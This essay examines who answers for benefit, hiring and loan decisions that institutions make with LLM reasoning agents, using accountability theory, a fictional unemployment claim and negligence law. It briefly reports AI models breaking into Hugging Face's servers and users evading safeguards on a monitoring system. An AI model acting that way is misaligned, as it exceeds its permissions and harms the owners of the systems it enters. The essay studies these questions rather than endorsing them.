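# Who answers for institutional decisions made with AI reasoning agents

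## What accountability means when a language model helps an institution decide

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and can then write text in answer to a request. Public agencies, courts, employers and companies now use them to prepare decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit, a job interview or a loan. A model may summarise the file, suggest an outcome or write the letter that gives the reasons, and some newer systems also carry out the decision. When the decision turns out to be wrong, or the person affected disputes the reason, usually more than one organisation was involved, along with the employee who approved it. Accountability is the usual name for the question of which of them has to answer for the decision, and to whom.

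People use the word "accountability" loosely. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, defines it in *AI accountability* as being able to assign responsibility for bad outcomes to "liable parties", which treats accountability and liability as the same thing. Writers on AI often borrow a narrower meaning from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens. Bovens, who was writing about the European Union, thought the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he limited it to something an observer could check.

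### An actor, a forum and consequences

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An actor can be an official or an organisation. A forum can be a superior, a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. When someone appeals against the refusal of an unemployment benefit, the agency is the actor and the appeal tribunal is the forum.

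The relationship has three stages. First, the actor informs the forum about what it did, by what procedure and with what result, and after a failure it normally also has to explain itself. Next, the forum can question the actor, either because the information seems inadequate or because the conduct itself seems wrong. Finally, the forum passes judgement, and the actor may face a fine, disciplinary measures, a reversal of the decision or just bad press. Some scholars would count explanation and debate as enough, but Bovens includes possible consequences because he thinks an actor who risks nothing is only handing over information. He prefers the term "consequences" to "sanctions" because in many countries an ombudsman cannot formally punish anybody but still gets people redress.

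Transparency, participation and control are often called accountability, but they fall outside this definition. An agency that publishes a description of its software is being transparent, and the description may be very useful to a forum, but nobody in particular has to read it and the agency doesn't have to reply to anyone. Consulting claimants before buying the software is participation, which happens in advance, whereas accountability concerns past conduct. Orders, budgets and laws control an agency without making it justify itself.

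Causal responsibility, moral blame and legal liability are separate matters too. A caseworker is causally responsible for a refusal if their click brought it about, but whether they deserve blame depends on what they knew and what they could have done differently. Liability is a legal duty to bear a loss or a penalty, and it can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. An agency can give a full account to a tribunal that finds no fault, and a company can pay to settle a claim without explaining anything. A forum's work can still involve several of these matters at once. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, describes accountability as involving "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", along with applying standards and having the means to sanction.

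An institution can also answer to several forums for one decision. Bovens lists at least five kinds: political, legal, administrative (auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen), professional, and social (interest groups and clients). They want different information and apply different standards. A tribunal might ask whether one refusal was lawful, while an auditor of the same agency might ask how many refusals were mistakes and what they cost.

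The forum has to work out which actor to call to account. Bovens describes four strategies. The forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, make the person at the top answer for everyone, hold any member answerable for the whole, or judge each person by their own contribution. He considers the last far better morally than making the top official or any random member take the blame. Courts and administrative bodies nonetheless often hold the organisation accountable, because they then don't have to reconstruct which official did what.

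### Reasoning models, traces and agents

A reasoning model is a large language model that its developer has trained to write out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A system without the extra steps answered "sugar cube" and gave a fluent justification for every line of the riddle. The reasoning system compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose a coffee bean. Whether a trace accurately describes how a model reached its answer is a separate question that has been tested often.

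An institution that uses a reasoning model often cannot read the trace of the model's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's documentation for companies that build on its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. A customer can request a summary, which a different model writes, but the newer models return nothing readable by default. The customer does receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning to send back when the conversation continues, so an agency could hold a record of the reasoning behind a refusal in its own logs and be unable to read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with the raw reasoning hidden and a summary available on request. OpenAI also publishes gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and run, and its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the operator of that model does get the raw text. An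 agency's choice of model may therefore determine whether a tribunal could ever see the trace.

An agent is a system built on a language model that plans several steps and acts through software tools. The definition isn't settled, but *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives a workable one based on three features. These are autonomy, or how far the system runs without a human between the instruction and the outcome; planning and decision-making, or breaking a goal into smaller tasks and changing course when something fails; and the ability to act on other systems, for example by updating a database. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same idea as a split between goals and solutions, in which the human sets the goal and the agent works out how to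 reach it. An official who tells an agent to prepare a claim for decision leaves it to choose which records to open and which of two conflicting statements to put in the summary.

Such a system can enter a decision at different depths:

- It can draft the reasons. An official decides to refuse, and the model writes the letter. The letter may then contain reasons that the official never had.
- It can recommend an outcome, which an official accepts or rejects.
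- It can act without prior approval, for instance by closing the claim and stopping the payments. If a human looks at all, they look afterwards.

Reed and colleagues draw their main dividing line before the last of these. As long as the system only analyses and presents information, a human in theory makes the final decision, and the institution has to use training and procedures to stop staff from rubber-stamping what the system presents. This line is less firm than it sounds, because a summary that leaves out the claimant's side of the story pushes the decision one way even if the system recommends nothing.

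For the decisions at issue here, it seems better to keep the role of actor for those responsible for the technology, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) do in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, than to give it to the model. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a test very close to that of Bovens and concludes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. Kun hopes to change that. Current models can give reasons and discuss almost anything at length, which weakens Kun's complaint about questioning and discussion, but a model faces no consequences for a false answer. *Follow the Norm* (2026), a paper on the reasons that language models give, also starts from Bovens and warns that human-like systems encourage people to treat them as accountable persons when they have no such standing.

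### The five parties

That leaves the people and organisations around the model. Five parties recur, though one company can fill more than one of the roles.

| Party | What it controls | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains the model | Training, built-in rules, how much of the trace customers get | Known weaknesses of the model | How customers use the model, and on whom |
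| Integrator: builds a working system from the model | Added instructions, data connections, tools, the screen that staff use | Its own instructions and design | The developer's instructions; daily practice in the office |
| Deployer: the institution that decides | Whether and where to use the system, staffing, time per case, rules for review | Its files, its caseload, the results of appeals | Suppliers' instructions, and weaknesses that they keep to themselves |
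| User: the member of staff | The approval, and whether to open the file first | The draft and the file | Most of the instructions; often the trace |
| Affected person: the claimant, applicant or patient | The information they supply, and whether to appeal | The letter and their own history | Nearly everything else |

Sources use different names for these parties. In EU law, the "provider" is whoever supplies the finished system. Reed and colleagues call the company in the middle the "deployer" and the institution the "user".

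Utah's unemployment insurance programme is a real example of the parties involved. In *Novatio Deploys AI-Powered Adjudication Assistant to Help Utah Modernize Unemployment Claims Processing*, Novatio Solutions (2026) announced that the programme was using an assistant that gathers information from claimants in conversation and gives adjudicators case summaries, timelines and "relevant legal insights". Google develops the underlying model, Gemini. Novatio is the integrator, Utah's Department of Workforce Services is the deployer, the adjudicators are the users and the claimants are the affected people. Novatio says that adjudicators keep full oversight and that the project went from concept to production in nine weeks. The announcement is a vendor's press release with no error rates, so it shows that such systems exist but very little about how well they work. Roles can also shift, as when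 Novatio trained Utah's technical staff to manage and develop the system, which makes the agency partly its own integrator.

The gaps in the table's last column have several causes. Reed and colleagues explain that an institution may not know about a risk that comes with the system it bought because the supplier keeps the information confidential, the supplier does not know either, or the risk appears only when components from different companies start working together. Cobbe and colleagues describe an "accountability horizon", sometimes only one or two steps away, beyond which an organisation in the chain knows little about the others. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that each organisation manages its own components and typically none can observe them all.

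A system prompt is a standing instruction that takes precedence over whatever the member of staff types. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model's developer writes one layer and the company that builds the application adds another, usually without seeing the first. Staff see neither. Asking the model about its instructions does not help much, because some suppliers tell it to refuse. One prompt that Microsoft suggests to its customers has the model describe its rules as "confidential and permanent".

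Neumann and colleagues also tested whether this hidden layer makes a difference by giving six commercial models information about 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. All six models described the groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt. In a second test, on 40 scenarios in which the model had to allocate resources, placing the information there could also push the rankings further from the baseline. The scenarios were artificial and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the size of the effect tells us little about a benefits office today, but the results do show that text a caseworker cannot see can change how a model ranks people for resources.

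### The office around the model

Scholars call such an arrangement "socio-technical", meaning that they study the model together with the staff, rules, contracts and workload around it. Cobbe and colleagues quote a description of these systems as "intricate, dynamic arrangements of people and code". *Computer Says No* (2021), a paper on organisational responsibility, uses Maranke Wieringa's definition of accountability for such systems, in which several actors must explain and justify what they did at various stages of a system's life.

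Accounts of the technology easily leave out workload. Boston 25 News' *DUA Director, State Labor Secy. takes Boston 25 inside system* describes the Massachusetts unemployment office, where staff verify a claimant's identity, then the wages, then investigate why the job ended. For the last step they need answers from both the employer and the claimant, and if the two do not match, they go back to both for a rebuttal. Only about 49% of claimants were getting paid within 35 days before the state raised that to roughly 74% by the end of 2025, against a federal benchmark of 93%. The report does not involve a language model, but it shows the kind of pressure under which an agency might buy one and a caseworker might decide that a tidy summary is good enough.

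### An invented claim

In a fictional case, a warehouse worker loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit. The agency uses an AI agent that an integrator built on a developer's reasoning model. The agent reads her form, the employer's reply and some emails, writes a summary, and drafts a letter refusing the claim on the grounds that she resigned without good cause. A caseworker with a long queue opens the draft and approves it two minutes later. The claimant says she never resigned, and that her manager told her not to come back after she questioned a shift change.

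The error, if there is one, could have come from the employer's form, from the agent's reading of the emails, from an instruction in the integrator's prompt about which source to prefer, or from something in the file that the letter does not mention. The caseworker may not know. The case raises these questions:

- Is the stated reason untrue, and is it what actually produced the refusal? Either could be the case without the other.
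- Who made this decision? The approval is the caseworker's, but two minutes is about enough time to read the letter and probably not the file.
- What counts as the agency's explanation: the letter, the summary, the trace if anyone can still read it, or what the caseworker remembers?
- Can the appeal tribunal get answers from the integrator and the developer, or only from the agency?
- If the claimant falls behind on her rent while she waits, who pays for that, and in what shares?
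- Would any of the answers change if the agent had sent the letter itself?

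## Theories of how responsibility is shared or lost

At least four parties might be to blame for the warehouse worker's refusal letter: the caseworker who approved it, the agency, the integrator and the developer. Some theorists think responsibility can vanish when so many people contribute to a decision, or be assigned to the wrong person. Others think an investigator can nearly always trace it to particular people's choices, and have drawn up schemes for doing so. Several of these theories predate language models, and the oldest is not about computers.

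### Many contributors with small shares

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Thompson argues, roughly, that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Many officials contribute to any government decision, in many different ways, so it is hard to say that any one of them is responsible for the result. The usual answers are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame everyone collectively, and Thompson thinks both distort the idea of responsibility.

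People often cite many hands as a reason for blaming nobody, but Thompson's own conclusion is nearly the opposite. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, goes through the excuses that officials give and finds most of them weak:

- *Someone else would have done it.* If this excused one official, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it in the absence of any other sufficient act.
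- *I didn't know.* This works only if the ignorance was neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive need not have foreseen the particular mistake. It is enough that they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because staff had strong incentives to hurry.
- *I had no choice.* Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose the range of options. They still chose among them.

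Thompson accepts that this can still leave something over, because the harm is sometimes much larger than the individuals' wrongs combined. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, think that claims of a shortfall in principle are "too quick" and arise mainly from theorists' method. Part of the disagreement seems to be about what counts as a shortfall. If the integrator wrote a bad instruction and the caseworker approved the letter carelessly, nobody is responsible for the whole refusal, but someone is responsible for each part. This fragmented responsibility is a nuisance for a claimant, who has to pursue two parties, but there is still someone to pursue.

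For the remainder, Thompson proposes what he calls design responsibility. An organisation appoints particular people in advance to monitor its procedures and change them when they produce errors. If the procedures fail again, everyone knows whom to ask. The overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements are hard to combine because people mostly gain that knowledge by working there and making friends. Thompson also admits the irony of addressing the problem of many hands by involving more people.

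AI agents may add further contributors to a decision. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect many hands to make accountability hard to track in large systems of interacting agents. Tech Policy Press argues that when a government official accepted or rejected one recommendation, there was one identifiable judgement to examine, whereas an agent's judgement is spread over its objectives, design and continual adjustments.

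### What computers added to the problem

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that four barriers were eroding accountability in computing. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) list them as many hands, bugs, the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Institutions, she argued, were handing consequential tasks to computers while each barrier gave someone a way to avoid answering for the results.

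The barrier of "bugs" is the habit of treating software errors as unavoidable, which lets developers dismiss them. For language models, this view has some mathematical basis. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, cites two proofs about "hallucinations", meaning fluent statements without support. One shows that a model calibrated to its training data must have an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear there only once. The other shows that any such model must hallucinate on some inputs. But an agency that knows its system will sometimes invent a resignation has more reason to check for that mistake, so the fact that some errors are inevitable is a poor excuse for failing to catch a particular one.

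The scapegoat barrier arises when people blame the machine as if it were a moral actor. An article on AIhub attributes part of the problem to the word "autonomy". Engineers use it for a system that runs without supervision, while philosophers since Kant have used it for a rational being's capacity to govern itself by principles it endorses. The article argues that a company that blames a failure on its system's "autonomous nature" diverts attention from the people who set the system's permissions and chose to deploy it. Lawyers writing on Mondaq note that California now bars defendants from arguing that AI autonomously caused the harm, though defendants can still dispute causation and fault.

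"Ownership without liability" refers to companies claiming property rights in software while refusing the responsibilities that usually come with ownership. This barrier depends on law and contracts, so legislators could remove it without any advance in computing, though the problem of many hands would remain.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias made a stronger claim in 2004, about machines that learn. His argument has three premises:

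1. We can justly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. The makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience cannot, in principle, predict or control everything it will do.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

So for some harms, nobody is responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or face a "responsibility gap" that its traditional ideas of blame cannot close.

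The argument is valid if "know enough" means the same thing in the first two premises, which is not obvious. Nobody at the agency could have predicted that the agent would misread this claimant's emails. If responsibility requires predicting the specific error, Matthias is right, but then a hospital manager who leaves a ward short of nurses isn't responsible for the resulting errors either, because no one could have known which patient would be affected. If foreseeing the kind of error is enough, as Thompson holds, the agency could easily have foreseen it. Matthias also had in mind machines that go on learning in use. Most models an agency would buy change when people at the supplier, not the agency, decide to update them.

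That leaves harms that occur despite sensible precautions and are of a kind nobody had good reason to expect. These are probably rarer than discussions of the gap suggest, and they occur without AI too. *Let Me Take Over*, a paper on human control of AI systems, takes the common view that organisations and individuals who benefit from developing, deploying or using a system can still answer for it. This is true, but it partly changes the subject to accountability, whereas Matthias was concerned with blame.

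Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci dealt with this ambiguity in 2021 by dividing the gap into four:

- A *culpability gap* exists when nobody deserves blame for the harm.
- A *moral accountability gap* exists when the people involved cannot understand or explain their own part in it. The caseworker may be unable to tell the claimant why she lost her benefit.
- A *public accountability gap* exists when a public body cannot explain its decision to citizens or to a forum such as a tribunal.
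- An *active responsibility gap* exists when designers, managers or staff are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or have no motive to carry it out.

These gaps can occur separately. The agency might admit that it trained its caseworkers badly but still be unable to explain the refusal. Or it might have a complete record that explains the refusal and shows that everyone behaved sensibly, leaving no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argued that organisations and laws, as well as learning machines, can cause each of the gaps. They proposed "meaningful human control", which requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its actions be traceable to at least one person who understands both the system and their own responsibility for it.

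Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it is worth worrying about. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that our practices of holding people responsible are varied and flexible enough to cope with the new technology. Peter Königs asked in 2022 when a gap is supposed to arise, and why it would be bad if it did. His second question is a good one, because if a claimant gets her money, an honest explanation and a corrected system, it isn't clear that she also loses something when nobody deserves blame. But most real complaints start because the claimant has received none of these.

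John Danaher goes further and welcomes some responsibility gaps. Some choices are tragic, in the sense that every option wrongs somebody, and the person who chooses bears a heavy moral and psychological burden. Danaher argues that handing some of these choices to machines can be worthwhile because it reduces that burden. Doctors deciding which of two patients gets the last ventilator might be an example. The argument does little to defend the unemployment agency, because whether the worker resigned is a question of fact, not a tragic dilemma, and the caseworker who handed over her case avoided only ordinary work.

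### Where the blame goes instead

In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish developed the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure. This protects the technological system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. She argues that automation spreads control over designers, managers and machines, but people still tend to blame whoever is at the controls, so operators take more blame than their control justifies. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009, after which official and public accounts concentrated on the operators and the pilots.

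Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, give the example of several language models offering therapy in parallel, with one human therapist who steps in when a model produces a flagged output. The therapist "isn't empowered but is made responsible when things go wrong". Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* gives an economic reason to expect more such cases. Producing another decision costs very little, while examining a disputed one takes a person's attention. As the volume grows, the organisation still formally assigns a reviewer, but the reviewer can no longer examine the work in practice.

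Elish's term "moral crumple zone" is easy to overuse. It does not fit a caseworker who could have opened the file and had time to do so but didn't bother. Applying it requires knowing how much control the person actually had, including whether managers would have tolerated a slower pace.

In a 2024 book, Dan Davies, a writer and former investment bank analyst, uses the term "accountability sink" for a rule book, best practice or computer system that separates the people who make a decision from the people it affects, so that nobody is blamed. He argues that people can be held accountable for a decision only as far as they can change it. When an organisation puts a decision into a rule or system, the employee who meets the customer can't change it and the manager who could change it never hears the complaint, so the organisation stops learning about its mistakes.

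*Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit over care for patients insured by UnitedHealth. The plaintiffs allege that a tool called nH Predict led to denials of care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. If the plaintiffs are right about appeals, almost none of the mistakes would have come back to the company as complaints, so the appeals process would have worked as an accountability sink. The company's defence, if correct, makes the reviewers the obvious people to blame, and they could become a moral crumple zone. An organisation could plausibly have both, with the sink operating day to day and the crumple zone appearing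 once there is a scandal.

Accountability sinks also have their uses. Strict rules stop officials from favoring their friends, and nobody would want every clerk to reconsider the law on unemployment benefit. But complaints need to reach somebody with the power to change the rule. Language models could make it harder to notice when they don't, because a model's reply is less recognizable as a standard response than a form letter. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that the affected person now often deals first with the system, which appears responsive, while the responsible human becomes less visible.

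### Tracing the decision back to people

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, starts from the human choices behind an output, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. His 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, as described in The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI*, sorts those choices into five layers:

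1. the objective, or what the developer rewards the system for;
2. training and alignment, including the choice of data, architecture and feedback;
3. deployment, which covers the intended audience, the permissions and the safeguards;
4. the user's instructions, including any attempt to manipulate the system;
5. care after deployment, meaning whether anyone watches for failures and responds to them.

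At each layer, Hilbert asks whose decision it was, whether it caused foreseeable harm that a reasonable alternative could have reduced, and how to divide the responsibility. He does not expect this to produce exact percentages. He names four obstacles: several companies' contributions are hard to separate, the evidence is inside opaque systems, later modifications change how a system behaves, and lawsuits take years. To address the evidence problem, he proposes that once a foreseeable harm has occurred, the presumption should be against the company, which would have to show that it had taken adequate care.

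Every system rests on human choices, but identifying a choice does not establish that anyone was at fault. Fault depends mostly on whether the harm was foreseeable, and Hilbert and Matthias disagree on exactly that point. For institutional decisions, the third layer also needs to be divided between the integrator, which may set the permissions, and the agency, which may decide how long a caseworker spends on each file.

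Chaturvedi and colleagues divide the system in a similar way but ask what each party could put in front of a forum. Their framework, LAAF, short for Layered Accountability Architecture Framework, has four layers, each with its own records:

- *Provenance.* The developer answers through the model card (a published description of the model), evaluation reports and disclosures of risk. A company that has adapted the model answers through records of what it changed.
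- *Application logic.* The integrator answers through application logs, the reasons for its design and a record of the documents that the system retrieved.
- *Human oversight.* The professional who reviews the output answers through the review record and the sign-off.
- *Governance and redress.* The deployer answers through its policies, its allocation of roles, its audit trail and its handling of complaints.

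Documentation is more practical than a list of choices, because a tribunal can ask for a document and notice when it doesn't exist. But a model card describes the model as released, which may differ from the system in use, and a log can show what the system produced without showing that it was right. The paper calls documentation the cheapest mechanism and the easiest to mistake for accountability.

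The LAAF paper predicts that the arrangement will break most often between the agency and the model's developer. An agency can give orders to its staff and can usually get changes from its integrator through their contract, but it has no authority over the developer. It can choose another model, negotiate terms or rely on regulation. LAAF also assumes that a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. If an agent acts first, according to the paper, prior authorisation and limits on what the agent may do would have to replace that review, and the deployer would need a way to reverse the agent's actions. The paper does not work out how to do this, and nobody has tested LAAF in a real deployment.

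In 2021, Percy, d'Avila Garcez and two co-authors first described an "accountability ecosystem" built around the team that developed an application. That made sense then, but many applications now depend on shared models from a few laboratories, which revise them without an advance schedule and only weakly understand the new capabilities and limits. Percy and d'Avila Garcez therefore want accountability to follow the supply chain, with each supplier answering for its own contribution through contracts, tests and certificates. They also want continuous monitoring of outcomes and some accountability for users who get round the safeguards.

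Their example is an invented agency that buys a system to find security threats in public communications. The agency gradually uses it for wider monitoring of the population, analysts find that certain prompts make the system infer people's political affiliations, and some users evade its safeguards. Under the revised scheme, the platform might notice the unusual usage, the developer might already have documented the problem with inferences, and the integrator might spot the departure from the intended purpose. This works largely because each company in the example has both the information and a reason to report it, but an integrator that reports its own customer risks losing the contract. The authors concede that without good tests, shared information and aligned incentives, such arrangements could end up "fragmented, performative, or captured by dominant actors".

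### Whether the AI itself should count

Some scholars would close the responsibility gap by giving AI systems their own legal status. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood (2025)* treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies can take apart and reassemble, for example to create an "individual" that others can contract with and sanction.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people and companies behind it without treating the system as a person. In their view, the law has never needed to look inside a mind to find intent. Courts infer it from conduct, and they convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay also separate three questions that are often confused in the debate, so that a court can settle attribution without settling status. *Status* concerns whether something is a legal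 person with rights, *attribution* concerns whose intent and responsibility the law finds in a piece of conduct, and *governance* concerns liability, regulation and insurance.

They offer courts five factors for deciding when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

- *Autonomy and initiative:* how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a human directed.
- *Goal persistence:* whether it kept adapting towards an objective when it met obstacles.
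- *Inducement of reliance:* whether its designers built it to win trust.
- *Opacity:* whether anyone can reconstruct why it behaved as it did.
- *Deployment context:* whether it worked in a high-risk field or with vulnerable people.

Gervais and Nay tested persistence by asking an agent to build server software while they introduced failures such as missing components and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different objective. This makes it less natural to say that the software just malfunctioned, but it doesn't help a court decide which company should answer. Opacity matters more when an explanation is disputed. If a defendant controls a system and cannot explain what it did, Gervais and Nay would let the court draw an inference against that defendant, which gives the agency a reason to keep usable records.

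Gervais and Nay present all this as mostly a matter of applying existing doctrine, including the rule that employers answer for their employees' wrongs. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, disagrees about that rule in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, written after OpenAI's models broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. He points out that an AI system is neither an employee nor a legal person with duties, so under current law there is no employee's wrong for the company to answer for. Weil seems right about current law, and McCabe, in *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?*, reports that courts have not fully tested how existing law applies. Gervais and Nay have a good case that courts could extend the rule without making AI a legal person, but a weaker case that the rule already covers AI.

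Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would classify AI systems before assigning responsibility. Their scheme, described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, borrows from medieval English law on animals and sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether somebody can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
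|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates people. | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers have modified. The law mostly tolerates it. |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients. The owner faces closer regulation. | Wolf: a network of agents beyond anyone's control. Regulators keep it away from anything dangerous. |

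To keep agents out of the wolf category, Weinstock proposes digital "dog tags" that identify an agent's owner, permissions and authority. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also calls for a system to register and identify autonomous agents. The Hugging Face break-in shows why that might help. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without learning which model was behind them. It found out five days later, when OpenAI came forward.

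For agents that nobody can trace to a human, Weinstock suggests liability on the model of a corporation, with insurance pools or compensation funds to pay victims. Shruti Rajagopalan, in an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question and replace. The corporate analogy looks weak because an untraceable agent has no such officeholders. Few institutional decisions raise this problem, since an institution such as a benefits agency is easy to find. But an identifiable owner does not always have to answer for what its AI does. New York City never had to answer in court after its MyCity chatbot wrongly told businesses that they could take a cut of workers' tips.

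### The unemployment claim under each theory

The theories give different answers about the warehouse worker's refusal, partly because they address different questions.

| Theory | Who would answer for the refusal | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | The caseworker for a hasty approval, the manager who set the pace, and the integrator for any bad instruction | Whether these shares add up to the whole harm |
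| Four barriers | Whichever party is blaming "the system" or "a glitch" | How to divide responsibility once the excuses are gone |
| Responsibility gap | Possibly nobody, if the agent misread the emails unpredictably | Whether such a misreading really was unforeseeable |
| Moral crumple zone | In practice the caseworker, probably unfairly | How much blame the caseworker does deserve |
| Accountability sink | In practice nobody, although somebody at the agency could change the system | Who compensates the claimant |
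| Hilbert's five layers | Each party whose choice made this kind of error foreseeable | The shares, and how the claimant gets the evidence |
| LAAF | Each party for its own records, with the agency handling redress | What happens if the agent sends the letter itself |
| Attribution | The agency and its suppliers, according to what each controlled | Which legal doctrine would carry this |
| Risk and ownership | The agency, as owner | How the agency and its suppliers divide the cost |
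| Supply chain | Each supplier for its component, and the agency for monitoring results | Who makes the developer cooperate |

The theories disagree most about the caseworker. By Thompson's criteria, a heavy queue reduces the caseworker's responsibility without removing it, and how much remains depends on what else they could realistically have done in two minutes. They could perhaps have sent the file back. If they would have lost their job for doing that regularly, most of the responsibility moves to whoever designed the queue. Elish would expect the agency's own account to leave this out.

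If the agent had sent the letter itself, the caseworker would not be involved, and LAAF's oversight layer would contain no review record. The answer under the Harvard scheme would be the same as before, because the agency would still own the system. Matthias's argument would be slightly stronger, but only if nobody could reasonably have expected the agent to send wrong letters. An agency that lets software refuse claims unsupervised would struggle to argue that.

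### Which claims evidence could check

Experiments will not settle some of the disagreement, because it is conceptual. Whether blame requires foresight of the particular harm or only of its kind depends on what we should mean by responsibility. So do Danaher's judgement that relief from tragic choices is worth having and the distinction between status and attribution. The Harvard categories are a classification, which can be more or less useful but not false.

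Other claims are predictions, although their authors don't always put them that way:

- *Operators take more blame than their control warrants.* Researchers can vary an operator's control in an experiment and measure the blame, or compare the findings of public inquiries with what the operators could actually have done. Elish's cases illustrate the pattern but cannot show how common it is.
- *Organisations with accountability sinks repeat their mistakes.* Agencies that send appeal results to the people who configure the system should correct errors faster than agencies that don't.
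- *Reviewers stop examining cases as the volume grows.* Time per case and the rate at which reviewers catch planted errors would show this. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that studies rarely measure override rates in real deployments.
- *Accountability breaks most often between the agency and the developer.* Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest going through documented failures and asking which layer would have stopped each one, while warning that published accounts can't establish what a layer would actually have caught.
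- *Nobody can foresee how these systems will fail.* A developer or agency could write down the kinds of error it expects before launch and compare the list with the errors that appear. The more of them it predicted, the smaller the gap that Matthias described.

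## How liability law would divide a loss caused by an agent

If the dispute over a refusal letter reaches a civil court, the judge has to decide who pays and how much. The last step is apportionment of fault, which divides the blame among the parties, usually in percentages. Because existing law is still largely untested on AI, much of the legal analysis uses invented cases.

The discussion paper that Singapore's IMDA published in May 2026 analyses one such case under two systems of liability. A working group of more than 20 lawyers, academics and officials produced it. Some members worked for OpenAI, Google, Meta or a large bank, though they did not speak for their employers. No member came from a consumer organisation. The group considered only private law, mostly Singapore's, and recommended no policy. Most members thought that contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving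 agents, but they expected that claimants would find proving their claims slow and expensive.

### What a claimant must prove in negligence

Someone who fails to take reasonable care can be liable in negligence for the resulting harm. The claimant must prove several elements, and AI agents make each one harder to prove.

- *Duty of care.* The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty. A Singapore court asks whether harm to the claimant was reasonably foreseeable, whether the two were closely enough connected (lawyers call this proximity), and whether any policy reason counts against a duty. A developer usually knows nothing about the individuals its customers make decisions about, so proximity is hard to show.
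- *Breach.* The defendant must have taken less than reasonable care. The group generally agreed that neglecting safeguards within one's own control would count, and that a deployer could also be careless in its choice of task for the agent. Members could not say how much care is enough. A developer who builds a more autonomous agent specifies fewer of its decisions, and it isn't clear at what point that becomes careless.
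- *Causation.* The breach must have caused the loss. An agent's behaviour often results from several parties' choices at once. Some members doubted that anyone could find the cause in the trained part of a system, since nobody can say definitively how much training data is enough. Others replied that difficult evidence is nothing new to the courts.
- *Remoteness.* The loss must be of a type that was reasonably foreseeable. Otherwise the claimant cannot recover it.

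The annex to the paper lists nine kinds of actor and the errors each might make. Deployers can use an agent for the wrong purpose or fail to test it periodically. Staff can accept its output without the checks their employer requires. Outsiders can give wrong information to an organisation whose agent then relies on it, as the warehouse worker's former employer may have done. The group also suggested considering how easily a claimant could discover each error. The worker would probably see the employer's form during her appeal, but she would be unlikely to learn what the integrator wrote in the agent's prompt about conflicting statements.

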